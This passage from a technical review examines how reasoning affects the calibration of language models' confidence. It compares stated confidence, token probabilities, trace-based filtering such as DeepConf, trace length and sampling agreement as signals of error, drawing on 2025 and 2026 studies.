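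Much of the first drop in ECE came from R1-Distill solving more problems correctly than Qwen2.5. When a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. Accuracy rose from 9.7% to 65.7%, while average confidence would have risen only from about 85% to 90%. Stated confidence also became better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. AUROC rose from 0.695 for Qwen2.5 to 0.813 for R1-Distill and 0.928 for Skywork, and higher accuracy does not automatically raise AUROC.

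On factual questions, Zeng and colleagues found that the smaller reasoning models were mostly worse calibrated than ordinary ones, apparently the opposite of what Yoon and colleagues found. Both teams tested Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, so the table below shows their results side by side. The first four rows come from Yoon and colleagues and the last two from Zeng and colleagues. FreshQA asks about current facts and includes questions with false premises, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions that these models rarely get right.

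| Questions | Form of confidence | Accuracy with reasoning | ECE, ordinary → reasoning | AUROC, ordinary → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Ten labeled levels | 73% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| NonambigQA | Ten labeled levels | 49% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| TriviaQA | Number | 72% | 0.195 → 0.184 | 0.735 → 0.806 |
| NonambigQA | Number | 48% | 0.374 → 0.380 | 0.672 → 0.770 |
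| FreshQA | Number | 36% | 0.438 → 0.483 | 0.732 → 0.769 |
| SimpleQA | Number | 7% | 0.623 → 0.702 | 0.615 → 0.611 |

Reasoning improves calibration a lot when the model chooses from labeled confidence levels. The gain nearly vanishes when the model gives a bare number, and as questions get harder, reasoning starts to make calibration worse. The studies also used different prompts and token limits, so format and difficulty may not be the only causes. But format made a difference even within Yoon and colleagues' own data. When they asked for a bare number on NonambigQA, reasoning failed to improve ECE in three of four model pairs, although AUROC rose in all four.

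Reasoning longer therefore improves how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more dependably than it improves the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. An overseer can correct a mismatch, and asking for labeled levels instead of a number is an easy first step. Such corrections help less when the model's confidence also separates right from wrong answers poorly, as R1-Distill's did on SimpleQA. It got 7% of the questions right, while its figures imply an average confidence of nearly 80%.

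Larger models also seem to benefit more from reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, had an ECE of 0.324 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.515 for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company. Yoon and colleagues likewise found that the advantage of reasoning grew with model size.

Zeng and colleagues also counted how often models declined to answer the factual questions. Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492 times and R1-Distill only 76 times. Their ECE figures cover only attempted questions, so the two models were scored on different sets. On the questions both attempted, R1-Distill still looked worse, with an ECE of 0.640 against 0.591 for Qwen2.5-32B. R1-Distill answered only 3.7% of the questions that it alone attempted correctly.

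### The experiment on climate statements

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports the best-known evidence that longer reasoning can make a model's stated confidence less accurate. The researchers took statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which labels many findings as low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid the labels and had models predict them. They scored the labels from 0 (low) to 3 (very high) and called a model overconfident if its average prediction was above the experts' average. As the reasoning budget of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash increased from 0 to 384 tokens, its overconfidence rose from 6% to 21.3%. On a second dataset, about which substances cause cancer, it rose from 15.6% to 35.6% by 320 tokens.

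The models predicted experts' confidence in each statement, and the experiment did not record how sure the models were of those predictions. If experts marked a statement "medium" and a model predicted "very high", the model overrated the evidence, but it might have been only 30% sure of its prediction. By the definitions used here, the result shows a bias in the models' answers and does not measure the calibration of their stated confidence. The bias still matters to anyone who uses a model to judge how settled a scientific finding is.

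This difference in task better explains why the result differs from Yoon and colleagues' than any difference in reasoning budget does. Gemini was more overconfident with a few hundred tokens of reasoning than with none, so the experiment does not show that moderate reasoning helps and only excessive reasoning hurts.

Accuracy was 41.7% with no reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The test had 300 statements, so each figure has a standard error of nearly three percentage points, and the early gain could be chance. The bias may also be specific to the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons, gave ratings only 0.066 above the experts' on the scale from 0 to 3, while Flash's ratings at its best budget were 0.265 above.

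Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3% with web search. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence limits models more than depth of reasoning does. However, the IPCC prints each confidence label next to its statement, so the search may simply have found the answers.

### Early commitment to an answer

More reasoning might make a model more confident without making it more often right. One proposed explanation is that the model settles on an answer in its first few steps, and everything it writes afterward supports that answer. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) formalize this idea in a simple model in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*.

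The model first draws a hypothesis h₀ from the answers it finds plausible. It then writes reasoning tokens R₁, R₂ and so on, each conditioned on the question, on h₀ and on the tokens so far. Let V be the set of tokens that support h₀. The consistency of the trace after t tokens is the share that belong to V:

C(t) = (1/t) Σᵢ 1[Rᵢ ∈ V], with i running from 1 to t.

The central assumption is that each supporting token makes the next one at least as likely to be supporting, so the expected value of C(t) never falls. Stated confidence is g(C), where g never decreases. The answer is right only if the initial hypothesis, h₀, was right, and the reasoning trace cannot change h₀. Under these assumptions, longer reasoning raises stated confidence without changing accuracy.

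Suppose the first hypothesis is right on 60% of questions. If average confidence is 70% after a short trace and 90% after a long one, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 10 to 30 percentage points. The ranking of answers by confidence gets worse only if confidence rises more for wrong answers than for right ones, or if all the scores bunch together near 100%.

The proof has a gap, because a higher average C does not guarantee a higher average g(C) unless g is a straight line or the whole distribution of C shifts upward. A larger weakness is that it assumes the model never abandons its first hypothesis. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models can revise an early answer, and calibration got worse when Yoon and colleagues removed backtracking.

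Their data offer little support for the theory. They wrote 47 trick questions and ran each three times at four reasoning budgets. The prompts set these budgets, which ranged from "answer directly" to working through several approaches. Only one model, the small Llama-3.1-8B, was tested at all four budgets. Just 42% of responses had a usable answer and confidence, and a model that hedges is probably less likely to give a usable number.

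Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.044 without reasoning to 0.104 with two or three sentences of reasoning, then fell to 0.050 and finally to 0.015 at the largest budget. Calibration was therefore best with the most reasoning, whereas the theory predicts that it eventually gets worse. Accuracy also rose, from 46% to 74%, although the theory assumes it stays fixed.

The figures are also inconsistent with each other. ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in the overall average but not in ECE. The reported gaps are 0.49, 0.25, 0.34 and 0.25, all far larger than the corresponding ECE values, so at least one set of numbers must be wrong. Both ECE and the gap are at their lowest at the largest budget.

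Early commitment is still a plausible explanation for some errors. Asked whether "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply that all C are A, Llama gave the same wrong answer with 100% confidence both with no reasoning and with a little. If early commitment is common, stated confidence partly measures how coherent a trace is rather than how likely the answer is to be right. Hiremath and Hiremath suggest stopping a trace when stated confidence exceeds the agreement rate among several continuations by more than 0.10. They have not tested this rule, and they note that it fails when all the continuations make the same mistake.

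### Giving a reasoning model more time

In Yoon and colleagues' main experiments, the model ended its own reasoning. When they appended "Wait" to force it to continue, calibration did not reliably improve. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than its quantity. Wu found that appending "Wait" usually changed nothing, which suggests that calibration did not reliably improve because forced extensions often contain little new exploration.

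Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, varied the effort setting instead, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high effort on five datasets. They write in the abstract that models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning", but their detailed results are more mixed. On average, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more.

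These results suggest that a model's confidence may barely depend on how hard a question is. When extra reasoning produces more right answers, accuracy rises toward the model's already high confidence. When the model lacks a fact it needs, reasoning cannot supply it, and any rise in confidence adds to the calibration error. Mei and colleagues found the same pattern across datasets, with ECE highest where accuracy was lowest. The correlation between ECE and accuracy ranged from −0.69 for Claude to −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

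The evidence for growing overconfidence comes mainly from questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on those questions is zero, so ECE equals average confidence. From low to high effort, average confidence rose by seven percentage points for o3-mini and by two for Claude. It is undesirable for a model to become more confident in errors it keeps making, but these figures exclude correct answers. If o3-mini's confidence in its correct answers rose by more than seven points, it could have become better at ranking them above wrong ones. Mei and colleagues did not measure AUROC, which would show whether it did.

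In another experiment, the extra computation went to a fresh copy of the model, which reviewed the finished trace and stated its confidence in the original answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA, when the reviewer was explicitly told to look for flaws. A neutral request to reconsider made average calibration slightly worse. Claude became more overconfident after reviewing its traces, and the share of its answers at 90–95% confidence nearly doubled. An overseer should therefore test a review step on the model in question before relying on it. The step also requires the full trace, which some providers don't show.

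Zeng and colleagues measured the length of reasoning traces but did not control it. On science questions, models were less accurate and stated lower confidence when their traces were longer, and this pattern was clearest for DeepSeek-R1. Harder questions lead to longer traces, so this does not show that length caused the errors.

Two studies from 2026 tested newer commercial models on numerical estimates. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. Each model gave an estimate and a range that should have a 95% chance of containing the true value. The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Among the nine models that could reason, ranges got wider relative to the estimates as reasoning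 effort rose, but effort made no significant difference to how often the ranges contained the true value.

*QuantSightBench* (2026) reports a better result for forecasts, where more effort generally improved the ranges, though the gain was modest for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and minimal for GPT-5.1. Models received background information with each forecasting question. This may explain the difference, because it gave them material to reason about, while the questions on population statistics mostly tested what they already knew.

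Correcting the ranges afterward worked much better than raising the reasoning effort. Hobor and colleagues set aside 30% of the questions and divided the error in each estimate by the width of the model's range. They found the value that about 95% of these ratios stayed below, then made each new range extend that many of its original widths on either side of the estimate. If the value is 3, an estimate of 40 with a range of 35 to 45 gets a new range of 10 to 70. The share of ranges containing the true value rose close to 95% for most models and datasets. The method requires questions with known answers, and the corrected ranges can be too wide to be very useful.

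### Confidence before and after solving

An overseer can also ask a model for its confidence twice, once before it starts on a problem and once after it has an answer. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that the first number is about whether the model can solve the problem, while the second is about whether this particular answer is right. If a model solves a certain problem in six attempts out of ten, its confidence beforehand should be 60%, but its confidence afterward should depend on how that attempt went. Someone with an answer key could measure the model's success rate, and so check the first number, by sampling many answers in parallel.

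*Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 state before and after solving a problem. Confidence after solving was often better, and the change was larger for multi-step problems than for the factual questions of TriviaQA. But Claude's confidence got clearly worse on logic problems, where its ECE rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 afterward and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695.

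The drop in AUROC is the more worrying of the two. Claude's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well the second time, even though Claude then had a complete solution to judge. For logic problems like these, an overseer of that model would have done better to use the confidence the model stated before it started solving.

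## Do token probabilities still show doubt after a model has reasoned?

The probability that a model assigns to its final answer often becomes a poor sign of doubt once the model has reasoned, because the reasoning trace usually already contains the answer. Probabilities from inside the trace can still help separate right answers from wrong ones, but in one audit, counting the tokens in the trace worked at least as well.

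A model computes token probabilities anyway, so using them requires no extra samples and no separate question about its confidence. However, an overseer can use them only where the provider exposes them.

### Measures built from token probabilities

Let pₜ be the probability the model assigned to the token at position t, given everything before it. If the answer is a single token, such as the letter B on a multiple-choice test, the *answer-token probability* is pₜ at the answer's position. Researchers often divide this probability by the sum of the probabilities of all permitted letters, so that the results add up to 1.

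For a sequence of T tokens, the *average log-probability* is (1/T) Σₜ ln pₜ. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an average log-probability of −0.47, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62 per token. *Perplexity* is the inverse of this per-token probability, here 1.6. Both measures can cover the answer alone or the whole trace.

*Next-token entropy* also depends on the probabilities of the tokens the model did not choose. At position t, it is Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln pₜ(v), where v runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread across many tokens.

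*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a related measure called *token confidence*: cₜ = −(1/k) Σⱼ ln pₜ(j), where j runs over the k most likely tokens. It is higher when the model is surer. If one token has nearly all the probability, the logarithms of the other tokens' tiny probabilities are large negative numbers, which the minus sign makes positive. The table compares the two measures for a choice among three tokens.

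| Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Token confidence (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 3.08 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.09 | 1.11 |

Token confidence varies widely from one token to the next, so Fu and colleagues average it over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens. The *lowest group confidence* of a trace is the smallest of these averages and is meant to find the trace's weakest stretch. *Tail confidence* is the average over the last 2,048 tokens.

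None of these measures distinguishes doubt about the answer from a free choice of words. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) gives an example from a logic puzzle about players who swap positions. The model began a sentence with "At", which had a probability of only 25%. The main alternatives, "After" (22%) and "Now" (17%), would have changed the wording but probably not the conclusion.

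### How a trace makes its answer predictable

Suppose a model is asked "How many days after 17 March is 5 June?" and its reasoning goes back and forth over whether to count the starting day. At the token that settles this, the two options may have nearly equal probabilities. The model leaves the day out and writes "so the answer is 80". Its final answer then only has to repeat a number already in the text, so it may assign 80 a probability of 99%. If it had counted the starting day, it would have assigned a similar probability to 81, which is wrong.

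The probability of an answer a to a question x is an average over all the traces r that the model might write:

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) P(a | x, r).

Suppose 70% of possible traces conclude 80, 20% conclude 79 and 10% conclude 81, and each trace makes its own conclusion almost certain. Then P(80 | x) is about 70%. But the answer token's probability in any one trace is P(a | x, r), which is close to 100% whichever number the trace reached. Because the model's doubt lies in which trace it happens to write, a single trace cannot show it, but ten independent samples can by reaching different answers.

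An overseer who samples several answers has to compare them with each other, because each answer's own probability doesn't show whether they disagree. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) points this out for *Monte Carlo sequence entropy*, the average negative log-probability of the sampled answers. If ten answers each have a probability of 99%, the measure is 0.01 nats, even when they split 7, 2 and 1 among three alternatives.

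Welch and colleagues call the effect *implicit answer conditioning*. They tested models that take both images and text, with and without step-by-step reasoning. In one example, the correct length was 2 inches, and the model answered 3 with and without reasoning. Its confidence in 3 rose sharply as its reasoning converged on that answer, and ended higher than without reasoning. Across their tests, reasoning usually improved accuracy, but measures based on the answer's token probabilities became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The decline was larger in a model trained to reason than in one prompted to do so. Agreement among ten samples remained a reliable sign of whether an answer was right, and often became a better one.

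Welch and colleagues found that longer traces went with lower confidence on average, so trace length alone does not seem to cause the effect. Reasoning that settles a question should make the model surer of its answer, so a rise in answer-token probability is not a fault in itself. The probability loses its value as a signal of doubt only if it rises about as much for wrong answers as for right ones.

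### Answer probabilities in different reasoning models

How far the probabilities collapse depends on the model. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) compared base models, instruction-tuned models and reasoning models on four multiple-choice tests, ranging from general knowledge to graduate-level science. They measured a model's confidence as the probability of the answer letter, which reasoning models gave after writing their reasoning trace.

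OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral put nearly all the probability on one answer letter, whether or not it was right. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities spread out and were calibrated about as well as base models, or better. Müller and colleagues connect this difference with how the models reason. The gpt-oss models and Magistral commit to one option early in the trace, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 consider several options at greater length.

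That explanation is incomplete. If a trace ends by naming one option, the letter that follows should be nearly certain, however many options the model considered earlier. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 may still spread probability across letters because some of their traces left the choice partly open. Many instruction-tuned models also put nearly all the probability on one letter without any reasoning, so a trace isn't necessary for a collapse. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training are responsible, but the developers have not disclosed enough to test this.

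Two details of the experiment also limit the comparison. The DeepSeek-R1 models were smaller Llama and Qwen models trained on R1's output, so the full R1 may behave differently. Magistral almost never finished its reasoning. The researchers cut its traces at 4,096 tokens and added a sentence saying it should now give a single letter, so its collapse was measured on interrupted traces.

Collapsed probabilities can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be useless for choosing which answers to check, like the flat signal in the table of ten invented answers. Müller and colleagues therefore plot the whole distribution of confidence next to ECE. They also argue that recalibration cannot restore differences between answers once the scores have lost them.

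Probabilities within a narrow range can still rank right answers above wrong ones. For example, a model that gives every right answer 99.9% and every wrong one 99.5% ranks them perfectly. AUROC measures how well the probabilities do this, and Müller and colleagues report it but do not use it to judge the methods.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that reasoning can reverse the order of token probabilities, which is worse than a loss of order. Some Qwen3 models can reason or answer directly with the same weights, so Althoubi could isolate the effect of reasoning. In the 8-billion-parameter version, a high log-probability for the answer indicated a correct answer with reasoning off but an error with reasoning on. An overseer who had set a rule for trusting answers with reasoning off would have trusted the wrong ones after switching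 it on. The result also shows that even if log-probabilities indicate correctness for one Qwen3 model in one experiment, they may not for another Qwen3 model or another test.

### Doubt in the trace when the answer shows none

Singal (2026), in *When Thinking Hurts*, looked for signs of doubt in both the answer and the reasoning trace. Singal gave 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph to two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, one that answers directly and one that reasons first, and measured how well entropy separated false "yes" answers from true ones. For the entropy of the answer tokens, AUROC was 0.899 in the direct version and 0.492 in the reasoning version, which is no better than guessing.

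The average entropy of the tokens in the trace did better, with an AUROC of 0.647 on the same questions and 0.764 on a second, harder set. Singal's headline figure of 0.786 pools the two sets. That is higher than either set's figure, probably because it also reflects how well entropy tells the two sets apart. The harder set supplied 129 of the 163 false answers and had much longer traces, so any measure that is higher on that set looks better after pooling.

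The reasoning version gave only 34 false "yes" answers on the photograph questions, partly because it gave no definite answer to 22% of them. With so few errors, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05. That is far too small to explain the fall from 0.899, but too large to tell whether trace entropy does better than trace length, which scored 0.710. The two versions were also trained differently, so the trace may not be the only cause of the fall.

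In another reasoning model, GLM-4.1V-9B, answer entropy did not collapse. It had an AUROC of 0.716, compared with 0.759 for trace entropy. All of these models chose the most likely token at every step. Singal notes that answer entropy might recover if the models sampled with some randomness, which is how people normally use reasoning models.

### Weaker hallucination detectors

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, asked whether reasoning makes wrong answers harder to detect in ordinary text. They first compared each model's answer-token probabilities on three multiple-choice tests, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. The table shows the results for two models on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

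| Model | Accuracy, direct → reasoning | Fall in answer entropy | AUROC, direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.5% → 97.7% | 72% | 0.860 → 0.774 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 67.4% → 87.9% | 93% | 0.782 → 0.702 |

On all three tests, AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.09 for these two models but stayed well above 0.5, so the probabilities still helped separate right answers from wrong ones even after a large fall in entropy. Some of the decline may also come from which errors remain. If reasoning corrects the mistakes the model was visibly unsure about, the remaining ones will be harder to detect, even if reasoning doesn't make the model more confident in them.

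Cheng and colleagues then tested eight hallucination detectors on three sets of factual questions and a summarization task, with four models, three reasoning prompts and two ways of judging correctness. AUROC fell in 440 of the 768 combinations, or 57%. That is not far above the 50% expected if reasoning had no consistent effect, and the combinations overlap too much to count as 768 independent tests.

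They conclude that detectors based on consistency among samples hold up best. Their counts only partly support this. AUROC fell in 48 of 96 combinations for EigenScore and in 56 for a version of SelfCheckGPT that looks for contradictions among samples, compared with 64 for perplexity. But it fell in only 41 for a detector based on the model's internal attention patterns. The counts also don't measure how large each fall was.

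Sampling can show doubt that a model's stated certainty does not. In one case, a model was asked for the actor Walter Matthau's first film. With reasoning, it gave a wrong answer and a stated certainty of 1.0, up from 0.2 without reasoning. Only three of 15 samples gave the correct title, *The Kentuckian*, so a majority vote would not have found it, but the disagreement among the samples was a reason to check the answer.

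Agreement between sampled answers also has a weakness when a model reasons. In all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning switched on, typically by 13 percentage points. Repeated samples from a reasoning model may therefore disagree less often on the problems it still gets wrong.

### Declining to answer as reasoning grows

Answer probabilities can still help decide whether a model has reasoned enough to answer. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, tested this on 30 competition problems with three-digit answers. They used budget forcing to give two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, between 500 and 8,000 tokens of reasoning. At each budget, they accepted an answer only if its probability exceeded a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

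As the budget grew, R1 gave more right answers, and its average confidence in its right answers rose. At the highest threshold, it answered few problems with a small budget and more with a larger one. Accuracy among the answered problems sometimes fell, mainly because the model attempted more problems. For example, if a model goes from 5 right answers out of 5 to 12 out of 15, its accuracy drops from 100% to 80%, but the user gets seven more right answers and three wrong ones.

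To weigh these against each other, Jurayj and colleagues gave one point for a right answer, none for declining and minus one for a wrong answer. In the invented case above, the score rises from 5 to 9. Requiring 95% confidence greatly improved both models' scores compared with always answering. The two models did about equally well when they had to answer everything, but R1 did much better at large budgets when both could decline.

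These results are compatible with implicit answer conditioning. At small budgets, the software often interrupts a model before its trace reaches a conclusion, so the answer's probability can be low because the reasoning is unfinished. The signal can therefore separate finished from unfinished reasoning even if it is poor at separating right conclusions from wrong ones. Rising confidence in right answers is not enough to show that it can do the latter, because confidence in wrong answers may rise too. With 30 problems, a difference of three percentage points amounts to a single problem.

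### Filtering traces by local confidence

Fu and colleagues look for doubt in the reasoning trace instead of the answer. Their method, DeepConf, samples many traces for one problem, discards those with low confidence, and takes a vote among the rest, weighted by confidence. They reason that average confidence over a whole trace can hide a short stretch where the reasoning broke down, so they score each trace by its least confident stretches or its ending.

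The table compares a plain vote among 512 traces with a vote among the 10% that had the highest tail confidence. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions.

| Model | Test | Plain vote | Vote after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 99.9% |
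| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Each of these tests has 30 problems, so the largest gain is about four problems and the loss in the last row is about one. Most of the gain came from filtering. When Fu and colleagues kept every trace and only weighted the votes by average confidence, accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. They acknowledge that strict filtering hurts accuracy when a model is confident in a wrong line of reasoning, because most of the remaining traces are then wrong.

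DeepConf can also save tokens by stopping low-confidence traces early. It first completes 16 traces to set a threshold, then stops any new trace once its window confidence falls below it. With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, the strict version used 84.7% fewer tokens than 512 full traces and was slightly more accurate (97.9% against 97.1%). DeepConf also stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote, so part of the saving comes from agreement between traces, which an overseer can measure without token probabilities.

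Althoubi found no such benefit when comparing seven ways of weighting votes by confidence with a plain majority vote, across eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 comparisons showed a reliable improvement after a correction for the number of comparisons. Weighting changed the answer in only 1.5% of cases. But Althoubi drew eight samples per problem, too few to discard 90% of them, so the result does not rule out gains from strict filtering of hundreds of traces.

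### How much of the signal is trace length?

Wrong answers tend to follow longer traces. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median incorrect trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one on four benchmarks, though the two groups overlapped heavily. Althoubi cites work by Devic and colleagues in which trace length had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models. This is again partly because harder problems take longer, but a model that has gone wrong on an easier problem may also keep revisiting its earlier steps.

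A confidence score can therefore appear to detect errors when it mostly detects length. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested this for DeepConf's lowest group confidence. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote 16 traces for each of 500 problems from the mathematics sets MATH500 and GSM8K. Mallappa compared right and wrong traces for the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems could not affect the result. He also excluded traces that hit the 8,192-token limit without an answer.

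| Score | AUROC on MATH500 | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter trace ranks higher | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest group confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest group confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

To remove the effect of length, Mallappa used a regression to predict each confidence score from the logarithm of the trace's length, then ranked the traces by the part of the score that length did not predict. Ranking them this way was no better than guessing.

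This is partly because a longer trace has more windows, and the lowest of many values tends to be lower than the lowest of a few. Averaging over 2,048 tokens doesn't remove the effect because, in practice, confidence drifts slowly over long stretches. If confidence varied independently from token to token, averaging would smooth out nearly all of the variation and the effect would be small.

Mallappa checked this within single traces. As the scored part of a MATH500 trace grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, its lowest group confidence fell by 0.74. Mallappa then shuffled the tokens' confidence values, which keeps the values but removes their slow drift, and the score fell by only 0.15. For an artificial signal with the same pattern of slow and fast variation but no connection to the reasoning, the score fell by 1.10. The method can therefore give a longer trace a lower score even if the model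 is no less sure.

The audit used one small model, and only 31 MATH500 problems and 96 GSM8K problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. On GSM8K, 75% of the traces were shorter than one window, so their "lowest" confidence was their average. Fu and colleagues reported their gains with larger models and harder problems, where the relationship between length and accuracy may differ. Still, the audit shows that a length effect can be mistaken for a confidence effect, and DeepConf's results do not include the comparison needed to rule this out.

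Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *Probability Is Not Enough*, which examined a method that multiplies the probabilities of selected tokens in the trace. When they replaced all those probabilities with one constant, so that the score depended only on how many tokens the method had selected, calibration generally improved. However, *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that in mathematics and logic, how uncertainty changes over a trace strongly predicts whether the answer is right. This pattern of change contains more information than a single minimum, but it could still vary with the trace's length.

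If length turns out to be the main signal, measuring doubt would require only a token count, though a rule based on length may not work on a new task. Singal set cutoffs on the photograph questions and applied them unchanged to the harder set. The cutoff for trace length accepted only 23% of the questions, with 88.7% accuracy, while the one for trace entropy accepted 46%, with 91.0% accuracy.

The most direct way to separate confidence from length is to compare right and wrong traces of about the same length on the same problem. If confidence is still higher for the right traces, it contains information that length does not. This is safer than removing the effect of length by regression, which can miss a curved relationship, but it needs many samples per problem to find enough matching pairs.

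Matching traces by length cannot show why length and confidence are correlated, though. In Mallappa's data, token confidence dropped sharply at words such as "Wait", and wrong traces contained more of these words. Real doubt could therefore both lengthen a trace and lower its confidence. If so, removing the effect of length would also remove some of the evidence of doubt.

*U-Space* describes an experiment that addresses this problem by keeping the question and answer fixed and lengthening the trace without adding information that should change the model's certainty. If the score still changes, length is the cause. An equally useful test would be to keep the number of tokens fixed, replace a sound step with a doubtful one, and see whether the score falls.

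## Which signal best separates right from wrong answers at equal cost?

For the same number of tokens, agreement among several short answers has separated right from wrong answers better than the confidence a model states after one short reasoning trace. When every sample contains a long trace, stated confidence usually does better than agreement. A score that combines the two does better than either alone, even with only two samples.

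Three studies compare the signals directly. Their main results appear to conflict, mostly because the studies differ in what each sample contained and how the researchers scored the signals.

Equal cost here means an equal number of generated tokens. Waiting time can still differ, because a model can generate ten samples in parallel but has to write one long trace from start to finish.

### Ten short answers or one longer trace

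In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, on 270 questions. About half tested factual knowledge, and nearly all the others were mathematics problems, from grade-school to competition level.

They measured stated confidence by using budget forcing to control how long the model reasoned, then having it give an answer and a percentage. They measured semantic entropy (the spread of sampled answers after grouping by meaning) by drawing ten answers without reasoning, and they used the answer from the largest group. The ten answers together took about 220 tokens, so the fair comparison is with one trace of about that length.

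| Questions | Method | Tokens | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 39% | 0.56 |
| All | Stated confidence, with reasoning | 223 | 55% | 0.72 |
| All | Semantic entropy | 218 | 37% | 0.88 |
| Facts | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
| Facts | Stated confidence, with reasoning | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Facts | Semantic entropy | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |
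| Mathematics | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | Stated confidence, with reasoning | 222 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | Semantic entropy | 241 | 25% | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy led by 0.16 on the full set but by only 0.05 on factual questions, where the reported margins of error overlap. Stated confidence with reasoning scored slightly lower on the full set than on either part. Pooling the questions means comparing right answers about facts with wrong answers in mathematics, and the model's percentages probably did not mean the same thing in both. Semantic entropy did about as well on the full set as on the parts, so an overseer with a mixed set of questions could use one threshold for all of them.

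However, reasoning produced 55 right answers out of 100 questions, while sampling produced only 37. Even a perfect signal of doubt could not get more than 37 right answers from sampling. An overseer who mainly wants to block errors might still prefer sampling, but one who needs as many right answers as possible would do better to let the model reason.

The difference in accuracy also makes the AUROC figures harder to compare, because the two signals were scored on different answers. A model that guesses at a competition problem without working it out may give a different wrong number each time, and semantic entropy easily detects such errors. Reasoning removes many of them, so stated confidence was tested on a different set of errors. A stricter test would score both signals on the same answers.

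Podolak and Verma found that stated confidence nearly matched sampling when the model reasoned for 200 tokens on factual questions and 3,500 tokens on mathematics. The mathematics figure is about 15 times the number of tokens used for ten short answers to a mathematics problem.

### Does exploration matter more than the measure?

Podolak and Verma conclude more broadly from these results that a model cannot directly access its own uncertainty. They argue that it must first explore possible answers, either in separate samples or within a reasoning trace, and that this exploration matters more than the measure applied afterward.

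Some of the evidence that reasoning helps stated confidence separate right from wrong answers is strong. The first 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.56 to 0.80. On factual questions, AUROC rose even though accuracy barely changed, so better answers cannot explain the improvement there.

The researchers also tested whether another model could infer the original model's confidence from its trace. GPT-4o-mini listed the candidate answers in each trace, the researchers turned them into lettered options, and GPT-4o-mini predicted which one the original model would choose. The researchers measured uncertainty as the entropy of GPT-4o-mini's probabilities over the letters. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, this measure had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for the original model's stated confidence.

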